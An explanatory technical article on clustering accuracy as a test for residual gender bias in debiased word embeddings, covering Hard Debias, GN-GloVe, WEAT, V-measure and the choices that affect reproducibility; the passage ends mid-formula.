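# Clustering accuracy as a measure of bias in word embeddings

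## Word vectors, the gender direction and the bias that projection misses

Clustering accuracy is a test for social bias in word embeddings, the tables of numbers that many language-processing programs use to represent the meanings of words. A researcher takes words that lean towards one of two social groups, usually women and men, has an algorithm sort them into two clusters using only their numbers, and counts how many words land in the cluster that matches their lean. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) made the test known in *Lipstick on a Pig*, which used it to show that words in two supposedly debiased embeddings still fell into a mostly male-leaning and a mostly female-leaning cluster. Developers of later debiasing methods adopted the test as a measure of bias.

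The test answered a worry about an older way of measuring bias, which works by projection.

### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding gives each word a vector, which is a list of numbers, often 300 of them. A training program sets the numbers according to which words occur near each other in a large body of text, without using definitions, so words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. Two of the best-known training methods are word2vec and GloVe. Much of the early work on bias used word2vec vectors for three million words and phrases, trained on Google News articles.

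Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word is *queen*. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to the Google News embedding and found the analogy in its title.

The usual measure of how alike two vectors u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them:

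cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. If all vectors have length 1, as in most of this work, the cosine is the dot product. Projection takes the dot product of a word's vector with a direction of length 1, which gives the word's position along that direction.

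In an invented example with three-number vectors, *he* is (0.6, 0.8, 0), *she* is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and *nurse* is (−0.48, 0.60, 0.64), each of length 1. *Nurse* then has a cosine of 0.768 with *she* and 0.192 with *he*. Subtracting *she* from *he* gives (1.2, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0) once scaled to length 1. The projection of *nurse* on this direction is −0.48, well towards the female end.

Embeddings of this kind, which date from the 2010s, are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector for both river banks and savings banks. Later models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Static embeddings are still in use, and Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new ones on recent text, partly because the 2014 set has no entry for "covid". They consider such vectors useful in low-resource settings,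 in models that must run with little compute and in interpretability research.

The embedding models that companies release in 2026 mostly represent things larger than single words. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 places text, images, video, audio and documents in one space. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) lists uses for the model that include semantic search, sentiment analysis and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents for a language model to draw on. *Gemini Embedding* (Dharmadhikari, 2025) reports that developers also use embeddings to select the documents, past conversation and tool definitions that an AI agent needs for a task. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes NVIDIA's newest family of models, which retrieves text and images of documents.

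### The gender direction and direct bias

In the invented example, the first coordinate is gender. Real embeddings have no coordinate labelled this way, so researchers derive a gender direction from words whose meanings differ mainly in gender. The simplest choice is the vector for *he* minus the vector for *she*, and Gonen and Goldberg define a word's bias as its projection on this direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to depend less on any single word pair, because paired words can differ in more than gender. For example, *man* is also a verb and an exclamation, and *grandfather* can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, while *grandmother* cannot. They took ten pairs (*she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, *Mary* and *John* and so on), computed the ten difference vectors and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. One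 axis accounted for most of the variation, and they called it g, the gender direction. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) repeated the analysis and found that the first axis accounts for about 48% of the variation and the first five together for about 80%. One direction therefore dominates, but it misses much of the difference between *she*-words and *he*-words.

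The gender direction partly matches the stereotypes people recognise. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked US crowd workers to rate occupations as female-stereotyped, male-stereotyped or neutral, and the ratings correlated at 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the she–he axis. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* lay furthest towards *she*, and *maestro* and *skipper* lay furthest towards *he*. A GloVe embedding of web text put the occupations in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one newspaper corpus or one algorithm.

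Direct bias is the lean of words that ought to be neutral. Let N be a set of such words, for instance names of occupations. Then

DirectBias = (1/|N|) · Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over every word w in N

where |N| is the number of words. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is: at c = 1 each word counts in proportion to its lean, and at c = 0 any lean at all counts in full. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, with c = 1, the result was 0.08. That looks small on a scale that runs to 1. But vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would average only about 0.046, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took the figure as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component.

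### Two ways to bring direct bias down

Hard Debias, the method Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, works on a finished embedding. Someone must first decide which words are gendered by definition and may stay so. They drew up a list of 218 from dictionary definitions, and a classifier trained on that list extended it to 6,449 across the three million entries. Everything else counts as neutral. The method then takes each neutral word, subtracts its component along g and stretches what is left back to length 1:

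new w = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The projection of every neutral word on g is now zero. A further step, equalizing, adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that each neutral word is equally close to both members. *Babysit* may still be closer to *grandmother* and *grandfather* than to *gal* and *guy*, but it is no closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*.

Hard Debias worked well on the measures of the time. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped in the original embedding and 6% after Hard Debias. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

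In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) objected that the classifier's mistakes in separating gendered words from neutral ones pass into the embedding, and that the method erases gender information that medicine and social science sometimes need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, deals with gender during training. It reserves the last coordinate of each vector for gender and adds two terms to the quantity that GloVe training minimises. One term pushes male words such as *waiter* and female words such as *waitress* apart in that last coordinate. The other penalises neutral words for any component along the gender direction in the remaining coordinates, and the program re-estimates that direction at the start of each pass through the data. Users can then keep or drop the gender coordinate.

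GN-GloVe requires training a new embedding, so it cannot debias an existing one, as *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out. It also reduces the projection of occupation words on the he–she axis less than Hard Debias does. Zhao and colleagues found an average projection of 0.080 for ordinary GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for GloVe after Hard Debias.

The two methods work differently, but each counts as a success when neutral words have zero projection onto the gender direction.

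### A measure without a gender direction

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) does not use a gender direction. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts, but used cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

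WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, mathematical and artistic words), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, male and female terms). For a single word w, the association is the difference between two average cosines:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The test statistic adds these up over one target set and subtracts the total for the other:

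s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over all x in X − Σ s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

A large positive value means that the words in X lie closer to A, relative to B, than the words in Y do. To test whether chance could produce it, one repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two new sets of equal size and counts how often the statistic is higher. The effect size is the difference between the two sets' average associations, divided by the standard deviation across all target words. In a GloVe embedding of web text, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.06 for mathematics and arts with male and female terms, and 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words. Psychologists conventionally consider 0.8 large, but Caliskan and colleagues warn that their "subjects" are words, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from people.

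In a debiased embedding, the choice of attribute words strongly affects the WEAT result. If the attribute sets A and B consist of pairs that Hard Debias has equalized, every neutral word has the same average cosine with both sets, so WEAT returns zero by construction. First names, which Hard Debias does not equalize by default, can still show a difference.

WEAT and projection can also disagree in practice. Kresin and colleagues removed principal axes of gender one at a time from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, a third static method. Removing the first axis brought direct bias nearly to zero, but the WEAT score fell more slowly and unevenly, which they attribute to associations spread over many dimensions. Some of the unevenness may be noise, since WEAT word lists are usually short, but the gap between the two measures appeared in all three embeddings.

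### Softball, football and indirect bias

Direct bias relates a neutral word to gendered ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues observed that gender could also affect where neutral words lie relative to each other, and called this indirect bias. To illustrate it, they subtracted *football* from *softball* and projected all the occupations onto the resulting direction, which placed each one on a scale between the two sports. *Receptionist* came third on the softball side, although the job has little to do with softball and neither sport is female or male by definition.

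To estimate how much of such a resemblance is due to gender, they compared the similarity of two words before and after taking out the gender direction. Write w⊥ for what remains of w once its component along g is gone. The gender share of the similarity between w and v is then

β(w, v) = [ w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖) ] / (w · v)

The gender share for *receptionist* and *softball* was 67%. The table lists the five most extreme occupations at each end, with the gender share in brackets, and the five most extreme after Hard Debias.

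| Softball end, before | Softball end, after | Football end, before | Football end, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| pitcher (−1%) | pitcher | footballer (2%) | footballer |
| bookkeeper (20%) | infielder | businessman (31%) | cleric |
| receptionist (67%) | major leaguer | pundit (10%) | vice chancellor |
| registered nurse (29%) | bookkeeper | maestro (42%) | lecturer |
| waitress (35%) | investigator | cleric (2%) | midfielder |

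The lists look better after the projection. *Receptionist*, *nurse* and *waitress* are gone, and *infielder* and *major leaguer* have appeared. But *bookkeeper* has only dropped from second place to fourth, and ten words on one axis are weak evidence about an embedding of thousands of words. Bolukbasi and colleagues claimed only "promising qualitative improvements", because nobody knows how much of the similarity between two words is due to gender. For example, *mathematician* and *geometry* both lean male, but they would be close neighbours even in a world without sexism.

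β also can't show whether gender bias remains after Hard Debias, because the formula assumes that g captures all of gender, and that assumption is in doubt. If neither word has a component along g, then w⊥ is w and v⊥ is v, so β is zero whatever the two words have in common. After Hard Debias, this is the case for every pair of neutral words.

To see what could go wrong, we can add *receptionist* at (−0.48, 0.64, 0.60) and *captain* at (0.48, 0.64, −0.60) to the invented vectors. If we then remove the first coordinate and rescale, as Hard Debias would, *nurse*, *receptionist* and *captain* all project to zero on the gender direction. But *nurse* and *receptionist* still have a cosine of 0.998, the same as before to three decimals, while *nurse* and *captain* have a cosine of 0. This is because the third coordinate, whatever it stands for, was correlated with gender in the original vectors,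 and Hard Debias doesn't remove it.

Gonen and Goldberg suspected that real embeddings were like this on a large scale. They observed that debiasing barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words, so *nurse* may no longer be closer to *she* than to *he* but still be near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. They asked whether the gender information is gone once no neutral word has a component along the gender direction.

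Answering this question requires a method that compares the words' positions relative to each other without using g. Gonen and Goldberg used K-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a set number of clusters, in this case two. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns each word to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. K-means is not given any information about which words used to lean male or female, so if the vectors no longer held that information, the two clusters should match the old leanings no better than chance.

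## How the test is run, step by step

Gonen and Goldberg compared each debiased embedding with an ordinary "original" embedding. For Hard Debias, the original was the Google News embedding before debiasing. GN-GloVe has no version from before debiasing, so they used a separate GloVe embedding trained on the same text.

### From 50,000 entries to two clusters

The procedure has six steps.

1. Take the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases. Drop any that contain capital letters, digits or punctuation, and any longer than 20 characters.
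2. Remove words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*, using the lists that came with each debiasing method. After this step 26,189 words remained for Hard Debias and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.
3. In the original embedding, scale the vectors to length 1 and project each remaining word on *he* minus *she*.
4. Keep the 500 words furthest towards *he* and the 500 furthest towards *she*. Their bias labels are "male-leaning" and "female-leaning".
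5. Look up the same 1,000 words in the embedding under test, and run K-means on their vectors with k, the number of clusters, set to 2.
6. Work out the share of words whose cluster matches their label.

The two vocabularies probably differ so much in size because the Google News embedding has separate entries for capitalised words, including many names, while the GloVe vectors are all in lower case. The 1,000 words make up only about 4% of the Hard Debias vocabulary and 2% of the GN-GloVe vocabulary. In the Hard Debias list, *petite* and *sassy* were among the most female-leaning words, and *burly* and *rookie* were among the most male-leaning. *Watercolors* and *teammates* barely made the list. Choosing the words differently can change the score considerably.

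The labels have to come from the original embedding. After Hard Debias, neutral words all project to zero on the gender direction, so labels taken from the debiased vectors would reflect little more than rounding errors.

Steps 3 and 5 also use slightly different directions. The labels depend on *he* minus *she*, but Hard Debias removes the main axis of ten word pairs. A word can therefore keep a little of its original lean along *he* minus *she* after debiasing.

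### The score

Give each female-leaning word the label g = 1 and each male-leaning word g = 0, and let ĝ be the number of the cluster that K-means puts the word in, also 0 or 1. For n words,

a = (1/n) · (number of words for which ĝ = g)

clustering accuracy = max(a, 1 − a)

*Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the score as the larger of a and 1 − a, so that it doesn't depend on how K-means numbers the clusters, which is arbitrary. If K-means separated the two groups perfectly but numbered the female-leaning cluster 0, every word would count as a mismatch and a would be 0, but the score would still be 100%. Taking the larger value also means that the score can never be below 50%, and that clusters unrelated to gender will score slightly above 50% on average.

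Gonen and Goldberg found a clustering accuracy of 99.9% in the original Google News embedding, and it was still 92.5% after Hard Debias. K-means put 1 word out of 1,000 in the wrong cluster before debiasing and 75 after it. Accuracy was 100% for ordinary GloVe and 85.6% for GN-GloVe, with 144 words in the wrong cluster for the latter.

These figures don't show that GN-GloVe debiases better than Hard Debias. The two methods started from different embeddings trained on different text, and the test used a different list of 1,000 words for each.

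### A six-word example

A reader can follow the calculation by hand with six invented words, each with one coordinate for gender and one for topic. A negative gender value means the word leans female.

| Word | Gender | Topic | Label | Cluster using both coordinates | Cluster using topic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 | female-leaning | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | −2 | female-leaning | 1 | 1 |
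| C | −2 | 1 | female-leaning | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 2 | male-leaning | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | male-leaning | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2 | −1 | male-leaning | 0 | 1 |

Suppose K-means starts with B and C as its two centres, a poor choice because both are female-leaning. A and F are nearer to B, and D and E are nearer to C, so the first clusters are A, B, F and C, D, E. Their averages, (−1, −1.67) and (1, 1.67), become the new centres. C is now nearer to the first centre and F to the second, so they switch clusters. The clusters are then A, B, C and D, E, F, with centres at (−2.33, −1) and (2.33, 1), and no word moves again. All six words match their labels, so the score is 6 out of 6. Any other pair of starting words leads to the same two clusters.

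A debiasing method might then delete the gender coordinate. The remaining topic values are −2, −2 and 1 for the female-leaning words and 2, 2 and −1 for the male-leaning ones. K-means puts the words with negative values (A, B and F) in one cluster and those with positive values (C, D and E) in the other. C and F are in the wrong clusters, so the score is 4 out of 6, or 67%. If K-means had numbered the clusters the other way round, a would be 2/6, but taking the maximum would still give a score of 4/6.

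The clusters still partly follow the labels because topic was correlated with gender in the original vectors. The example only shows the mechanism, though. With only six words, split into two clusters of three, the lowest possible score is 4, so a score of 4 isn't evidence of anything.

### Settings that can change the score

Wang and colleagues ran the test on several of the same kinds of embedding, also with 500 words on each side, and got some very different results.

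| Embedding | Gonen and Goldberg | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, original | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| word2vec after Hard Debias | 92.5% | 74.3% |
| GloVe, original | 100% | 100% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 100% |

The two teams' scores for the original embeddings agree closely, but those for the debiased ones differ by 14 to 18 percentage points, and in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues still got 99.7% for GN-GloVe when they dropped its gender coordinate before clustering, so the gap for GN-GloVe doesn't seem to arise from only one team having dropped it.

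The two papers don't give enough detail to show what caused the differences. For Hard Debias, one possible cause is how the words were labelled. Wang and colleagues labelled words by their cosine with a gender direction based on the ten word pairs, and Hard Debias removes that same direction. Their debiased vectors would then keep none of the lean that defined the labels. They also considered it unnecessary to scale the vectors to length 1.

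Scaling (or normalisation) matters because K-means works with straight-line distances. If u and v both have length 1, then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so words are close together exactly when their cosine is high. Without scaling, the lengths of the vectors also affect the clusters, and two words that point the same way can be far apart. Gonen and Goldberg assume normalised vectors when they define the projection, but their paper doesn't mention whether they normalised the vectors for K-means.

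The results can also vary with the starting centres, because k-means can stop at a local minimum, where further rounds don't improve the clusters even though better ones exist. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several random starts and keep the run with the smallest sum of squared distances between the words and their centres. Keeping the run with the highest clustering accuracy would be a mistake, because the labels would then influence the clustering.

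The number of starts can depend on the software version. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, K-means made ten starts by default until version 1.4, and now makes only one when it chooses centres in the standard way, according to scikit-learn's *KMeans*. A script from 2019 that relies on the default may give a different score today. The change also matters for teaching, since Model AI Assignments, a collection of teaching exercises, includes one modelled on Gonen and Goldberg's paper.

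Setting a seed, the number that initialises the random choices, makes a run repeatable, but the result may still be atypical, so it is better to report the spread of scores over several seeds. Gonen and Goldberg published their code, but their paper doesn't give a seed, a number of starts or the software used for K-means.

These choices are visible in the code of Responsibly, a Python library for measuring and adjusting bias. The code normalises the vectors, sets the seed to 1, clusters the full vectors and returns the larger of a and 1 − a. Responsibly's *Demo* attributes the differences between its numbers and the published ones to slightly different preprocessing of the embedding. But the library also picks its 1,000 words from a much larger vocabulary, because it includes every entry that it treats as neutral. For the Google News embedding, that means 2,997,983 entries instead of 26,189.

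A score is therefore hard to reproduce unless the researchers report the vocabulary filter, the labelling direction, the normalisation, the number of starts, the seed and the software version.

### V-measure

Some researchers use V-measure instead of counting matches. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, based it on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let C stand for the labels and K for the clusters. The entropy of the labels is

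H(C) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the labels

where p is the share of words with a given label. With 500 words on each side, H(C) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. H(C|K) is the uncertainty about a word's label that remains, on average, once we know its cluster. H(K) and H(K|C) are the same quantities with labels and clusters exchanged. Then

homogeneity: h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

completeness: c = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

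V = 2hc / (h + c)

Homogeneity is 1 when no cluster contains words with different labels. Completeness is 1 when all words with the same label are in the same cluster. Rosenberg and Hirschberg combined the two because either one alone is easy to satisfy. Putting every word in its own cluster gives perfect homogeneity, and putting all the words in one cluster gives perfect completeness. Their general formula can weight one more heavily than the other, but the version above weights them equally.

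V-measure needs no maximum, because renaming the clusters doesn't change the value, as scikit-learn's *v_measure_score* notes.

V-measure and clustering accuracy are on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly. Accuracy runs from 50% to 100% and V-measure from 0 to 1, and the relation between them isn't a straight line. When there are equally many words with each label and the two clusters are also of equal size, the formula reduces to

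V = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

which gives these values:

| Clustering accuracy | V-measure |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.99 |
| 92.5% | 0.62 |
| 85.6% | 0.41 |
| 66.7% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0 |

A V-measure of 0.62 thus looks much lower than an accuracy of 92.5%, but both can describe the same clusters.

If the clusters differ in size, even this conversion fails. Suppose 1,000 words split into two clusters of 500, each with 50 words in the wrong cluster. The accuracy is 90% and V is 0.53. If one cluster instead has all 500 female-leaning words plus 100 male-leaning ones, and the other has the remaining 400 male-leaning words, the accuracy is still 90%. But V is 0.62, partly because the second cluster contains only male-leaning words.

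In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) used V-measure to test debiasing methods that alter the training text. They derived a gender direction from 23 pairs of family words, such as *boy* and *girl*, and took the 500 words at each extreme of that direction in the undebiased embedding. For each debiased embedding, they reduced these words' vectors from 300 dimensions to two with t-SNE, clustered them with K-means and computed the V-measure.

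The t-SNE step makes their scores even harder to compare with the 2019 accuracies. t-SNE draws high-dimensional data on a plane and is designed to keep near neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve larger distances. K-means then clusters the points in this drawing instead of the original vectors. The drawing also depends on t-SNE's own settings and random start. The Responsibly library uses t-SNE only for the picture and runs k-means on the full vectors.

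The best method in Hall Maudslay and colleagues' comparison swaps gendered words and first names in a random half of the training documents. It gave a V-measure of 0.420 on Gigaword, a collection of news text, and 0.609 on Wikipedia, which they reported as reductions of 58% and 39% compared with no debiasing. If the clusters were equal in size, these values would correspond to accuracies of about 86% and 92%, down from nearly 100%. Both measures show an improvement, but it looks much larger in V-measure.

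### Other names for the same score

Hall Maudslay and colleagues call their V-measure results "cluster purity", but purity usually means the share of words that carry the most common label in their cluster. With two clusters and equally many words of each label, purity in the usual sense equals clustering accuracy and can't fall below 50%, so the 0.420 can't be an ordinary purity score.

Wang and colleagues call the clustering score the "neighborhood metric". They describe it as the share of a word's nearest neighbours that lean the same way, but then give the K-means formula. The name fits the description better than the formula. Gonen and Goldberg had proposed a neighbour-counting measure of that kind in the same paper as the clustering test, as a separate experiment. Their neighbour-counting measure doesn't use K-means and gives a value for each word, whereas clustering accuracy gives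 one value for the whole list.

"Clustering accuracy" has a second meaning. Rosenberg and Hirschberg report that researchers commonly used the term for a score that matches each label to its best cluster, then combines the share of the label's words that are in the cluster with the share of the cluster's words that have the label.

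## Choosing the words to be clustered

Gonen and Goldberg clustered the 1,000 words with the most extreme projections onto *he* minus *she* in the original embedding. Later researchers kept this rule but changed the direction, the excluded words or the length of the list. Researchers can instead cluster a fixed list, such as names of occupations.

### Extreme words or a fixed list

Picking the words that were most male-biased and most female-biased before debiasing is convenient because it works for any embedding, gives equal numbers of each, and doesn't require anyone to judge which words are stereotyped. Leftover gender information should also be easiest to find in these words.

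The drawback is circularity, because the bias labels come from the same embedding whose vectors K-means then clusters. An example with random vectors shows how much this matters. If 26,189 random vectors vary equally in all 300 directions, the 500 vectors at each end of any chosen direction lie on average about 2.4 standard deviations from the middle. These 1,000 vectors therefore have about six times as much variance along that direction as along any other. K-means is designed to keep distances within clusters small, so it would split the vectors along that direction and recover nearly all the labels, even though the vectors hold no information about gender or anything else.

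Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and K-means could split the words along one of those instead of the chosen direction. A score near 100% before debiasing is therefore not quite guaranteed, but it is very weak evidence of how biased an embedding was, because random vectors could reach it too. Gonen and Goldberg's scores of 99.9% and 100% for the original embeddings are mostly a check that the procedure works. The score after debiasing is more informative, because removing the chosen direction from the random vectors would leave nothing to distinguish the two groups, and the score would drop to about chance.

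A fixed list avoids the circularity if the labels come from outside the embedding. Labels for occupations could come from the crowd ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues collected. The WEAT word sets are already grouped, but they are short. With two sets of eight words, a single word changes the score by 6.25 percentage points. Mathematical words would also probably separate from artistic ones by topic alone.

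Labels can also come from psychology. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, built a list from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire with 20 traits considered desirable in men and 20 in women. They dropped traits missing from the Google News embedding and added related forms such as *assertiveness*, giving 27 male and 31 female words. They then compared each word's gender bias in the embedding with its label in the inventory, and did the same for animal names such as *lioness*. Agreement was poor, with average kappa scores from 0.17 to 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some word pairs did worse than chance on the traits, and *compassionate*, a feminine trait in the inventory, came out male on one measure.

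With labels like these, even an undebiased embedding might score well below 100%, so the starting score would carry some information. But a low score could mean either that the embedding lacks the stereotype or that the 1974 labels don't match how people write today. A fixed list also can't reveal stereotypes that its compilers didn't think of.

### Which words define the direction

If the labels come from a gender direction, someone has to choose the words that define it. *He* and *she* are very frequent, so their vectors are learned from a lot of text, and a single pair is easy to report and reproduce. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to depend less on any single pair, so they combined ten. They first tested each pair on words suggested by crowd workers, 100 gendered by definition and 100 by stereotype, and counted how often the suggested female words were closer to the female member of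 the pair, for example closer to *she* than to *he*.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of pair matters by computing the lean of 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with each of the ten pairs separately. For ordinary projection, agreement between the pairs on whether an occupation leaned male or female had a kappa of only 0.45, and only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way under all ten pairs. On a closely related measure, *surgeon* leans male with *she* and *he* but female with *woman* and *man*. Capitalization matters too, since the labels from *gal* and *guy* matched those from *Gal* and *Guy* barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.03).

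Such reversals should affect the clustering test less, because it uses only the most extreme words, while many occupations lie near the middle of the scale, where a small change is enough to flip the label. But the choice of pair also determines which words count as extreme. On average, 69% of the changes from one pair to another moved an occupation's projection by at least one standard deviation. If the projections follow a bell curve, a word must lie roughly two standard deviations from the mean to make Gonen and Goldberg's list. Using a different pair could therefore change a good part of the list.

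Hall Maudslay and colleagues took their 23 family pairs from a standard set of analogy questions, such as *boy* is to *girl* as *nephew* is to *niece*. The set was not designed for debiasing, so the direction is not exactly the one that Hard Debias removes. This makes it a more independent test of whether gender information remains, but it also reintroduces some of the circularity.

Suppose the random vectors are labelled using one direction and the debiasing method removes another, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.8. Along the part of the labelling direction that survives, the two groups still lie on average about 1.5 standard deviations either side of the middle. K-means could score well above chance from this separation alone. This may help explain why Gonen and Goldberg, who labelled words with *he* minus *she*, got a higher score after Hard Debias than Wang and colleagues did.

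### Which gendered words to leave out

Words such as *mother* and *queen* should keep their gender after debiasing, so including them would raise the score without indicating bias. But it is not always clear which words to exclude. Gonen and Goldberg published 20 of their 1,000 words for Hard Debias: the five most extreme and the five least extreme for each gender. The table sorts them by the most likely reason for their gender lean.

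| Likely reason | Female-leaning | Male-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, or concerns female bodies or clothing | *mums*, *bra*, *breastfeeding*, *burqa* | none |
| Sports reporting | none | *rookie*, *training_camp*, *journeyman*, *teammates*, *knee_surgery* |
| Stereotype | *petite*, *sassy*, *sew*, *watercolors*, *diets* | *burly*, *hero* |
| Unclear | *watchdogs* | *playable*, *grinning*, *impersonation* |

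Some of these placements are debatable (*petite* is also a clothing size). But *mums* is a word for mothers that the exclusion lists missed. *Breastfeeding* leans female for biological reasons, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues observe that words like *breastfeed* and *uterus* have no male counterpart. *Knee_surgery* is hardly a male stereotype. It is probably on the list because news articles mention knee surgery when athletes have it, and sports pages are mostly about men.

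If the 20 words were typical, about 45% of the list would lean because of definition, anatomy, clothing or sport. If all of these landed in the right cluster and the rest split evenly, the score would be 72.5%, well short of 92.5%. So these words alone probably don't explain the result, unless many of the others also follow topics such as sport and fashion. But twenty words are a small sample, and they come from the top and bottom of the list.

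The exclusion lists vary. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran the Hard Debias classifier on two other embeddings, it marked 2,141 words as gendered in one and 7,146 in the other. They don't mention excluding gendered words from their own clustering test, so their 1,000 words may include some. Wang and colleagues excluded every gendered word that the debiasing methods used. They also tested a stronger version of Hard Debias that removes the gender direction from gendered words too. It got the same clustering score as the ordinary version because the two differ only in words excluded from the test.

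### How many words

Wang and colleagues ran the test with 100, 500 and 1,000 words per side.

| Embedding | 100 per side | 500 per side | 1,000 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GloVe after Hard Debias | 59.0% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 100% | 99.7% | 88.5% |
| word2vec, original | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| word2vec after Hard Debias | 79.5% | 74.3% | 79.8% |

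Longer lists include words nearer the middle of the scale, so their scores should be lower. The scores do fall for GN-GloVe, but for GloVe after Hard Debias the score rises by nine points, and for word2vec it dips and recovers. One possible reason for the rise is that 200 word vectors in 300 dimensions contain many accidental patterns, and K-means may settle on one of them. With 2,000 vectors, a weak but consistent difference is easier to find.

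Some of the variation may be noise. If words fell into the right cluster independently of each other, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points for the 59.0% score and about one point for the longest lists. But related words tend to switch clusters together, so the true uncertainty is larger. Wang and colleagues give one figure per list, without a range.

The length of the list also affects comparisons between methods. Double-Hard Debias, Wang and colleagues' method, removes an extra component of the vectors before applying Hard Debias. On word2vec it beat Hard Debias by 8.5 points with 100 words per side, but by 22 points with 500 and 23.1 with 1,000. To choose the extra component, the procedure tries several and keeps the one that gives the lowest clustering accuracy for the top 500 words per side. The test words therefore overlap with the words used for tuning. It would be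 fairer to choose the component with one set of words and report the score for another.

A list of 500 words per side is a reasonable default because it allows comparison with the 2019 results, but these figures don't show that 500 is the right length. Reporting results for several lengths takes little extra work.

### Frequency and part of speech

The two halves of the list can differ in ways unrelated to gender, such as word frequency. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) measured the lean of 222,144 words in embeddings of the English Wikipedia, using eight female and eight male words such as *she*, *he*, *sister* and *brother*. Frequent words leaned male on average with both GloVe and the skip-gram version of word2vec, and rare words leaned female with GloVe.

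To test whether the text itself caused the link between word frequency and gender, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order five times and trained new embeddings. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, so no real association with gender can remain. Frequent words still leaned male, and rare words in GloVe still leaned female. They attribute this to the different frequencies of the gendered words. In their corpus, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times.

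Two other experiments changed word frequencies directly. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) varied how often *he* occurred while keeping the frequency of *she* almost constant. In GloVe, more occurrences of *he* made frequent words more male and rarer words more female, whether people considered the words male, female or neutral. The shift was sometimes large enough to reverse which of two words was more male. Wang and colleagues doubled the sentences containing *boy* and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference vector between *boy* and *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*.

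In the clustering test, a GloVe list may therefore have more common words on the male side and more rare ones on the female side. Words of similar frequency also tend to lie in the same region of an embedding, so k-means could get a high score by separating common words from rare ones. The problem is probably smaller for the Google News embedding, where Valentini and colleagues found a large male shift only among the 100 most frequent words. Double-Hard Debias removes an extra component that is supposed to capture frequency, and removing it lowered the scores. This gives some indirect support to the frequency explanation. But Wang and colleagues chose that component for its effect on the score, so the drop doesn't show that frequency was the cause.

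The female-leaning and male-leaning words may also differ in grammatical form, which could affect the clustering because adjectives tend to lie near adjectives and plurals near plurals. The 20 published words differ little in part of speech, with about seven nouns on each side, but four of the female-leaning words are plurals, compared with one of the male-leaning words. Zhang and colleagues found that *surgeon* leans male and *surgeons* leans female with the same pair, *she* and *he*, so a word's form can affect which way it leans, as well as its meaning.

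A researcher can deal with both problems by matching the lists: for each female-leaning word, choose a male-leaning word with the same part of speech and a similar frequency. Another option is to take the labels from the text instead of the vectors. Valentini and colleagues describe a measure that does this:

bias(x) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

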